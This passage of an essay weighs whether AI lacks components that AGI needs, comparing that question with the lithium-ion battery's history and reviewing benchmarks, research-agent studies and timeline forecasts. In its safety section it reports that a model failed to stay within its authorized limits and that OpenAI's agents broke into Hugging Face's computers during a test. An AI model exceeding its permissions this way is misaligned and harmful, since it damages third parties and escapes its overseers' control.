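The battery's history therefore supports the claim that a technology can be delayed for years because it needs new components that research on the existing ones does not produce. It gives weaker support to the claim that each discovery has to follow the one before. Eisler describes the battery as the product of many strands of research. Researchers could have pursued the two decisive strands, the oxide cathode and the carbon anode, in parallel from the early 1970s.

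## Does AI lack components that AGI needs?

The battery's history suggests an argument that AGI is still a long way off:

1. The lithium-ion battery had to wait for separate discoveries that more work on its existing parts did not supply.
2. Present AI lacks components that AGI needs.
3. Scaling, meaning more computing power, data and training with the same basic methods, will not supply them.
4. Finding them will take many years.

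Therefore AGI is probably far off.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so the version above is a reconstruction. Korn Ferry's *When Technology Hits a Wall*, an article about stalled technologies, comes closest. It raises the possibility that AI will stall too, but it discusses the lithium-ion battery only as an example of how slowly battery life improves. Many researchers hold premise 2 or premise 3, usually without mentioning batteries.

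Premise 1 is roughly right for the high-voltage cathode and the carbon anode, although researchers could have looked for both at once. Premise 4 matters only if AI lacks something that scaling won't provide.

### How to tell whether a component is missing

The three tests for an enabling component apply here too. Premise 2 is that AI without the component is not AGI and that no substitute would do. Premise 3 is that more effort on existing methods would not supply the component.

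A low test score doesn't establish that AI lacks a component AGI needs. A model may do badly because its developers never trained it for the task or never gave it the right kind of input. As with the battery, whether a component is missing also depends on what the product has to do.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt to list what AI lacks. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They used a standard theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities worth 10 points each, adapted psychologists' tests to AI, and scored two of OpenAI's models.

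| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, and GPT-5 scored zero on only one of those four, the storage of long-term memories. So a zero in 2023 was a poor predictor of which abilities would stay missing. GPT-4 scored zero on vision and hearing partly because the version assessed could not take in images or sound.

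The total can mislead, because a system could reach 90 without being able to store long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend reporting the separate scores along with the total.

Nobody seems to have scored a newer model by this method. In August 2026 the definition's website still gave only the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, also relies on the 2025 results when it concludes that AI does not yet meet this definition. The scores are therefore good evidence about AI in 2025 but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

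Premise 2 could also be true even if nobody can name the missing component. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (Second Thoughts, 2025), Steve Newman wrote that current AI wasn't AGI but that he didn't know why. He considered memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, and found them all debatable. Similarly, few battery researchers in 1976 would have named carbon as the missing part.

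### Continual learning and long-term memory

Continual learning is a model's lasting improvement from experience after developers deploy it. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. A model can use what is in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but a new session starts from the same weights. A new employee, by contrast, is usually much better at the job after six months.

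One way to test continual learning is to teach a model a procedure or preference, start a new session weeks later and check whether the model applies it without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues include tests of this kind, along with tests of memory for stories, events and exact sequences.

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he thought AGI was about a decade away, partly because AI systems lacked continual learning. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in an April 2026 interview that researchers still have to solve continuous learning, as well as memory and more consistent reasoning (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*).

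Even some people who expect AGI soon agree about this gap. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort possible advances into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They think continual learning needs a standard breakthrough and that ordinary work can probably fill every other gap in the table. Khoja also worked on the AGI definition.

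It is harder to say whether a substitute would be enough. A model can keep written notes, search a database or reread a long record of its work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that rereading a huge context takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

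But an employer might not care whether a model's weights had changed if its notes let it do the job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out a related ambiguity in the 2025 definition, which does not specify whether performance that depends on prompting is enough. Notes can clearly store a customer's address or a list of failed experiments, but it is less clear that they can store the kind of skill people build through months of practice.

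Continual learning is therefore the best candidate for a missing component, but the case for it depends on how much people can improve its substitutes. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects a solution close to existing methods. In an August 2025 interview that Khoja and Hiscott quote, he suggested training models to learn better within their context, or updating their weights while they work.

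### World models

A world model is an internal model that predicts what an action will do. Someone about to pull a tablecloth can foresee that the glasses will fall. An AI with a good world model could compare several plans by predicting their results before acting on one.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, is the best-known advocate of the view that language models lack a world model. He argues that predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world behaves, and that new designs should learn from video and similar data. Khoja and Hiscott count him among the researchers who think world models may need more fundamental advances.

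Video is hard to learn from directly. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a system trying to predict every pixel faces an unmanageable number of possible futures. Knowing what cars and red lights are helps a system predict what a car will do at a red light. LeCun proposes that the system predict an abstract description of the next moment and ignore details such as the movement of each leaf.

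Researchers can test physical understanding by showing a model videos and asking whether the events are possible. On IntPhys 2, one such test from Meta, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Scores rose much faster on SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of SPACE in 2024, and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close both gaps, but rapid progress on SPACE is only weak evidence that scores on IntPhys 2 will also rise.

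Some of the weakness may be in perception. On a visual intelligence test called Raven's Progressive Matrices, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given written descriptions of the puzzles instead of pictures. A model that can solve a puzzle in words probably has the reasoning it needs but lacks good enough vision, a different problem that may have a more routine solution.

### Learning from few examples

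People often learn a new task from one or two examples. According to the forum post, deep learning models often need hundreds or thousands. The post cites MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play 57 Atari games but could not have played a 58th without more training.

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, made a broader version of this point in November 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, and that models generalize much worse than people. (To generalize is to apply what one has learned to unfamiliar cases.)

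People and language models both bring prior experience to a new task. An adult who learns a card game in five minutes has already played other games, and a language model has already been trained on a large part of the internet. A fair comparison therefore has to use tasks that are new to both and measure how much experience each needs to learn them. ARC-AGI-3, described below, is designed to do this.

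### Reliable work on long tasks

A model can be good at each step of a long task and still rarely finish it. If every step has to succeed and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. A model that succeeds at 99% of steps completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% for a model that succeeds at 99.9% of steps.

Success rates multiply across the steps of a task, so a modest improvement at each step can look like a new ability over the whole task. Small losses on each cycle compound in the same way to wear out a lithium metal anode. A model that can notice and correct its own mistakes does better than this multiplication predicts, while one that repeats the same mistake may do worse.

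Hassabis asks for more consistency in roughly this sense. Sutskever also stressed reliability in 2023, when he compared AI with self-driving cars and said that optimistic people who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. But unreliability would show that a component is missing only if researchers found that the error rate stopped falling as they improved models by existing methods, or that some errors came from a cause those methods don't address.

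### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure whether AI can handle problems it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. François Chollet, one of its founders, introduced the first test in 2019.

The third version consists of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets no instructions and is not told the goal. It has to press keys or select cells, watch what changes, work out the rules and then win each level. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so factual knowledge helps little. The foundation keeps its scoring games private.

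Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A model scores (10/100)², or 1%, on a level if it takes 100 actions and the human standard is 10. Using fewer actions than the human standard earns a small bonus, but matching it on every level is enough for 100%. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of the total.

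When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. That is far below the 6.7% a model would have scored by completing only the easy first level of every five-level game as efficiently as a person. Slightly newer models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

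These results looked like good evidence for premise 2. In January the foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had said that success would require "new AI capabilities" such as exploration, planning and memory. A March survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), suggested that language models' poor performance on interactive tests pointed to "fundamental gaps" in how they explore.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the task, which is the same for every developer's model. With a second harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context, Astra scored 99.9%. In a run with this second harness, it also took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

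This is strong evidence that Astra can build a world model of a small, unfamiliar world from little experience. It took notes in its own compact code, recording the games' rules, including where objects were and what each control did. When another harness let it run programs, it wrote maze solvers and a tool that checked its predictions against what happened. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the 2025 definition, has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. Astra's behaviour partly supports his view that symbols are useful, but here the neural network produced them itself.

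However, the games are much simpler than the world. Their rules don't involve chance, nothing changes while the player is thinking, and every level has a definite way to win. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Developers could also have trained models on large numbers of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs that puzzles from the two earlier tests had influenced models' training, since Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour codes without being told them. ARC Prize reports no such sign for Astra, but keeping the test games private cannot rule out training on similar ones.

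### Is context-management software a component?

The two harnesses differ mainly in what information is available to a model from earlier moves. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model writes. OpenAI's method also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and it compacts long histories to fit the context window.

Astra scored 62.7% without OpenAI's method, so the harness can't explain most of the change since March, despite the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The method also didn't produce a near-perfect score when OpenAI tried it on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled, but from a low starting point, and that in one game the model went from solving at most the first level to solving all six.

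Memory also had a large effect on Astra's scores. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it reasons before each move. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With OpenAI's method, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with the effort set to none. Astra could evidently work out most of the games, but it scored much lower when it had to compress everything it had learned into notes.

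Whether the software is an enabling component depends on the goal. Astra beat every earlier model without it, but no model has matched people on this test without something like it. The software also seems to have come from ordinary engineering. Keeping a model's reasoning is a fairly obvious thing to try, and OpenAI describes it as turning on two settings. The software is therefore closer to Sony's coarser cathode powder than to the carbon anode.

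The 99.9% is arguably Astra's real score, since a human player also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, but ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. Either way, the software is not specific to these puzzles. Harnesses designed around particular games are much less informative. In the foundation's early tests, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

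General methods of this kind often start as external aids and are later trained into the models. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Outside researchers first added it to GPT-3, and OpenAI later trained it into its o1 model.

None of this gives Astra continual learning. The software preserves what the model has learned during a game, but the scores don't show that Astra would play better a month later. The scores weaken the claim that AI lacks memory for a single task, but they don't justify raising the zero in the 2025 table.

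### AI-written research papers

Unlike a puzzle game, a research project has no built-in signal that it has succeeded. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents (models that can use tools and carry out many steps) on this kind of work. They gave the agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. They then asked an author of each paper to review the result.

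The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. One question was how to describe and control the personas language models adopt. The other was how a model that works with tables could detect that new data differ from the data it learned from.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering. They had surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven colleagues who answered a survey question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also thought that the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own.

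The agents failed mostly at deciding what to do with their results. They tested ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, quickly abandoned the ideas and presented the failures as findings. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and decided that no useful signal existed, a conclusion the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called a "huge leap". In the other project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after about five. Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent.

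The agents also had good advice available. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. But the agents treated serious and minor criticisms alike, and mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

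These results suggest that the models lacked something, but the failures don't closely match any one of the four proposed components. The agents ignored instructions on page limits and exploration time, which could be a problem of reliability over long tasks. Giving up on good ideas too early looks more like poor judgement. The researchers disagree about whether to blame judgement, creativity or a tendency to get locked into an early conclusion.

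The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. More importantly, it tested models from before Astra, so it doesn't show that Astra would fail in the same way. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 isn't evidence that it would write a better paper, either.

The standard is also high. A typical well-educated adult could not write an acceptable paper for a leading AI conference in six days, so a model could fail this test and still meet the 2025 definition of AGI. Failing matters more if AGI has to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including research. Hassabis's "Einstein Test", described in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, is even harder. It would require an AI trained only on knowledge from before 1912 to derive general relativity. Although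 passing would be impressive, failing would not show much, because nearly every physicist of the time would have failed too.

### Will scaling supply what is missing?

Supporters of premise 3 can point to ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 test. For about five years, developers made language models much larger and trained them on more text, and the models improved at most things but hardly at this test. Progress came when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models learned to reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* says that in March 2026, the newest models still did poorly on the 2019 test if they could not reason this way.

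By the strict definition, then, scaling did not supply reasoning. Researchers needed a new training method before they could improve reasoning with more computing power. This is fairly similar to the battery, where improving lithium metal cells never turned them into carbon-anode cells.

The same episode also counts against the argument as a whole. Reasoning about new problems was a missing ability in 2023, and by 2025 GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 on it. Developers found the method while scaling, and it worked with the models they already had. People who say "scaling" will reach AGI often mean this whole programme, including new training methods and added software. Premise 3 is much less plausible if it means that the whole programme cannot work.

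Astra's score is hard to use as evidence for either side of this dispute because OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to show how much of the improvement came from size, practice on similar tasks or a new method. If the improvement came from size or practice, premise 3 was wrong about exploration. Premise 3 may have been right if the improvement came from a new method, but that discovery took months.

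Scaling may fall short partly because present training works best where a computer can check the answer. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether they are correct. Programming and mathematics often meet these conditions, but deciding whether a research question is worth another month does not. Kirgis and colleagues' agents went wrong on decisions of this kind.

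Those agents' reviews suggest a possible way around the problem. If an AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can use its verdicts to train other models to do better research. The study can't show whether the reviewers are that reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing the same reviewers on a mix of strong and weak papers would be more informative and would bear directly on premise 3.

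AI may also help to find whatever is missing. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* reports that in November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, said AI models were increasingly helping to develop their successors. This is a company's account of its own work, and helping with engineering is different from discovering a missing component. New models have also overtaken those of September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 moved ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of AI ability in November, but a higher rank doesn't show whether a model can keep learning after its training.

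The evidence for premise 2 is good for continual learning, mixed for research judgement and reliability, and weaker than it was in March for world models and learning from few examples. Premise 3 is plausible for continual learning if scaling means only more of the same. But someone can accept both premises without accepting the conclusion. Hassabis still lists missing capabilities, yet in a *Wall Street Journal* profile, carried by Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he said he expects AGI within two to three years. He and Karpathy agree that AI lacks continual learning, so much of their disagreement is about how long the remaining work will take.

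## Would missing AI components take as long to find?

The battery's main steps between 1976 and 1991 came four to six years apart. Premise 4 of the argument assumes that AI's missing components would also take many years to find. Even if AI lacks continual learning and one or two other components, AGI is far off only if researchers are slow to find them. AI researchers work under very different conditions from the battery chemists.

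### How far apart AI's advances have come

Histories of today's language models usually include four steps. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large enough transformer could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In 2022 OpenAI built ChatGPT using human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. The first reasoning models followed in 2024. The gaps between these steps are three, two and two years, on average a little under half as long as the gaps between the battery's steps.

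But not every step on this list was an enabling component. The table shows the results of the three tests, with the reasoning models of late 2024 as the product.

| Advance | Does the product fail without it? | Could more work on older methods have supplied it? | Was there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | Probably not, because older designs were slow to train on huge amounts of text | Not at the time |
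| GPT-3 | Yes | Yes, since it was mostly a much larger GPT-2 | Does not apply |
| Human feedback | Probably | No | Partly, by training on written examples of good answers |
| Training to reason | Yes | Not by making models larger | Partly, by prompting a model to work in steps |

GPT-3 was a result of scaling. Training on human feedback was a new method, but researchers had published it by 2017, so they mainly spent the two years before ChatGPT applying it. On a strict count, the only new discoveries were the transformer and the training of reasoning models, which came seven years apart. That gap is longer than any between the battery discoveries.

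The time between successes is also weak evidence of how long each search takes. In the waiting-time model used for the battery, if three searches run in parallel and each takes five years on average, the first success comes after an average of 1.7 years. A field running many searches at once can therefore report a breakthrough every couple of years while some of its searches go on for decades. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that neural networks tend to forget old tasks when they learn new ones, so the search for continual learning is more than 35 years old. For most of that time, though, few people worked on it and computers were far weaker.

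### Erdil's case for a long wait

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on AI forecasts at the research organisation Epoch AI, made the best-known argument that uses a count of capabilities to predict a long wait. In April 2025 they told Patel that people should ask how many big capabilities AI still needs and how quickly it gained the earlier ones.

Besiroglu estimated that AI had gained one big capability roughly every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. Over about ten years, it had learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason, write code and do mathematics. He suggested that AI might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently, and understand images and sound as fully as people do.

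If each capability took three years, three more would take nine years. If each needed a thousandfold increase in computing power, three more would need a billion times as much. Besiroglu thought computing power could grow only another thousand to ten thousand times before data centres, chip factories and power stations took up a sizeable share of world output. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach his limit in about four to seven years, after roughly one more capability. This helps explain why Erdil didn't expect AI to be able to do all remote work until about 2045. Besiroglu's forecast was somewhat earlier.

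The count of AI capabilities depends on how they are grouped, as does the count of the battery's discoveries. Besiroglu grouped reasoning, coding and mathematics together. Someone who separated them would find that capabilities had arrived faster, but would probably also list more that were still missing.

Patel objected that recent capabilities had taken little extra computing power to add. Turning a language model into a good chatbot took about 1% more, and training it to reason also took a small fraction of the total. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight, because in 2015 nobody had the chips, text or efficient models it needed. This is a good point about 2015, but those things now exist, and the next capability may need only a small addition to them.

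One item on Besiroglu's list improved soon afterwards. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how programmers began handing whole projects to AI agents in late 2025, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin found no progress on supposed obstacles such as continual learning or world models. The best explanation he had heard was that more data, computing power and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) had made the models less likely to fail at each step.

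AI has improved less at work that is hard to check. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that an AI agent manages for a company called Andon Labs. The agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés fail, so this is only mild evidence that AI lacks some ability.

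Besiroglu also said he would change his view substantially if an AI could download an unfamiliar, newly released computer game and play it to the end. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is partial evidence of this ability, but the benchmark's games are far smaller than most commercial ones.

### How quickly researchers can search

Battery chemists had to wait for results from their cells. Whittingham's 1,100 cycles would have taken about three weeks if each charge and each discharge lasted 14 minutes, and Mizushima spent a year measuring the cobalt oxide cathode. By contrast, the AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of small experiments in six days.

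Large AI experiments are slower and expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Researchers compete with customers for chips, and Wiblin reports that the rent for a 2022 Nvidia chip rose by half in about six months. Some AI tests also take as long as battery tests. AI researchers can't quickly find out whether a model gets better at a job over six months, just as battery researchers couldn't quickly find out whether a cell would last for years.

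AI also has many more researchers. Whittingham joined a group of six at Exxon, and four people did most of the work on the Oxford cathode. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 statement about managing the speed of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of such companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. More groups should find missing components sooner, but the leading companies use similar methods and hire from each other, so ten of them would speed up the search less than ten independent groups would.

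Useful results spread quickly. Yoshino found the Oxford paper about two years after its publication. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026, the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were separated by only 22 points on a rating based on people's votes, so voters would prefer the first to the fourth only about 53% of the time. The companies publish much less about their methods than the Oxford group did, so their similar ratings may come partly from independent discovery instead of copying. Either way, a component that one company finds probably won't stay unique to it for long.

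Manufacturing should take less time as well. Engineering the battery and searching for a manufacturer took six years after Yoshino's patent, whereas a company can put a new training method into its next model and sell it online. A component that required new chips or many more data centres would take longer.

### Money and demand

Asahi Kasei had 200 working cells in 1986 but no buyer, whereas AI companies already have buyers. Wiblin puts Anthropic's annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) at $47 billion in May 2026. Reuters, citing a single source, put Anthropic's figure above $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in September. All three figures are unaudited.

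Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, provides firmer evidence because as a listed company it must publish accounts, though auditors fully examine only the annual ones. Fortune reports that Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier. Wiblin estimates that investment in AI data centres and equipment will be about $600 billion in 2026. By comparison, Moli Energy's investors put in C$120 million over the company's whole life.

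Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, also uses Nvidia's revenue in his forecast. He estimates that remote workers worldwide earn roughly $20 trillion a year, and treats that as the revenue AI would reach if it could do all their work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially at its past rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so his median estimate for full automation is about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

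The slowdown on which Erdil's longer forecast depends had not appeared by mid-2026. He noted that since early 2023 Nvidia had been adding about $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter, so its percentage growth was falling. Over the year to July 2026, it added about $50 billion a quarter. At that year's growth rate, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion around early 2032. That rate may not last, because few industries keep doubling every year at this size, and companies buy chips partly for work they only hope AI will do.

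Demand affects both what researchers look for and how hard they look. Wiblin explains that AI companies concentrate on coding because computers can check the results, programmers are expensive, and better coding helps with AI research. A model that learned a company's work over several months would also be worth a lot, so a lack of buyers is unlikely to hold back continual learning.

### AI's effect on the speed of AI research

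AI can help with AI research, whereas lithium cells could not help chemists find a better anode. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

AI can do a lot of the work on a project without speeding it up much, because the remaining steps still take time. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it.

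METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later gave a higher estimate. After four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, it concluded on 5 November that the company was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so its estimate and Anthropic's September finding do not necessarily conflict.

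If better AI produces still better AI, progress could keep speeding up without any more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this feedback would have to be. They measured ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on about 40 tests, and multiplied three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × response of AI ability to better algorithms

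The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is greater than 1. They set the first at about 1, because algorithms had improved about as fast as research effort had grown, and the third at 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. Anthropic staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. At 15% per point, the same improvement would have made them more than nine times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is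 rising, so the feedback could become self-sustaining later.

Feedback can shorten a search even if it doesn't sustain itself. If research on a missing component goes twice as fast, a five-year wait becomes two and a half. But it is doubtful that the speed-up extends to that kind of research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may be good at improving test scores but less useful for major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. They also consider that the opposite could happen, with an AI trying only to raise its scores discovering how to keep updating its weights after deployment.

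Work inside the companies may also go less smoothly than the tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete in the company's own work at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so Naam's evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate.

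### Safety as the missing part

A safe anode was the last major battery part chemists found, and safety could also delay AI. In September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

Moli Energy also had a product that worked but was not safe enough to sell. In both cases, the property that made the product useful also made it dangerous. Lithium metal stores a lot of energy because it reacts so readily, and an agent that can act for hours without supervision can also take many actions that nobody asked for. Rare faults in either product are hard to find in a laboratory.

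OpenAI found the fault before release, whereas Moli learned of its fault when a phone caught fire. The recall helped put Moli into receivership within months, but OpenAI had other models to sell. An unreleased AI model can still do harm, though. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That break-in is more like Exxon's laboratory fires than Moli's recall.

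OpenAI seems to have moved on quickly. According to *2027*, a personal blog by The Random Archivist, OpenAI published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for a newer model on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI rates the newer model, which the blog calls Astra 6.2, as High in capability for AI self-improvement. If OpenAI solved the earlier problem in those seven weeks, ordinary engineering was enough and safety was not a missing component in this case. But a company can publish a system card for a new model without fully solving the old problem.

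Safety also affects the timing of AI differently from that of batteries. Moli's battery was useless until people could carry it safely. An AI company can use an unreleased model for its own research, so a safety problem might delay AGI's release by years but its invention by much less. Governments or companies could also slow development itself, and the delay would then depend on their decisions as well as on the missing science.

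### Waiting times and forecasts

The table applies the model used for the battery to a case where AGI needs three more components. It gives the average total wait and the chance of having all three within two years and within ten years.

| Average wait for each | Searches | Average total (years) | All found within 2 years | All found within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | One after another | 3 | 32% | Over 99% |
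| 1 year | In parallel | 1.8 | 65% | Over 99% |
| 5 years | One after another | 15 | 1% | 32% |
| 5 years | In parallel | 9.2 | 4% | 65% |

The wait for each component matters much more here than whether the searches run in parallel. AI companies are working on memory, reliability and world models at the same time, so the parallel rows are more realistic unless one component depends on another. With Besiroglu's figure of three years per component, finding them all in parallel would take 5.5 years. The history of AI does not show which wait is right, because the answer depends so much on which advances are counted.

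Most forecasters do not count missing components. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) instead extends a trend in how much AI speeds up programmers to forecast an Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In a simple version with Kokotajlo's estimates, AI makes programmers twice as fast in August 2026, the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder requires a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028.

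This method has no separate step for a missing component. That is reasonable if ordinary progress will supply whatever coding needs, but otherwise the trend could stop early. Brendan Halstead made some allowance for such problems by lowering the full model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

After METR's report, the group moved its forecasts earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. The term means a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, puts the chance of such a system arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE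 tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little below 30%, about double its author's earlier estimate.

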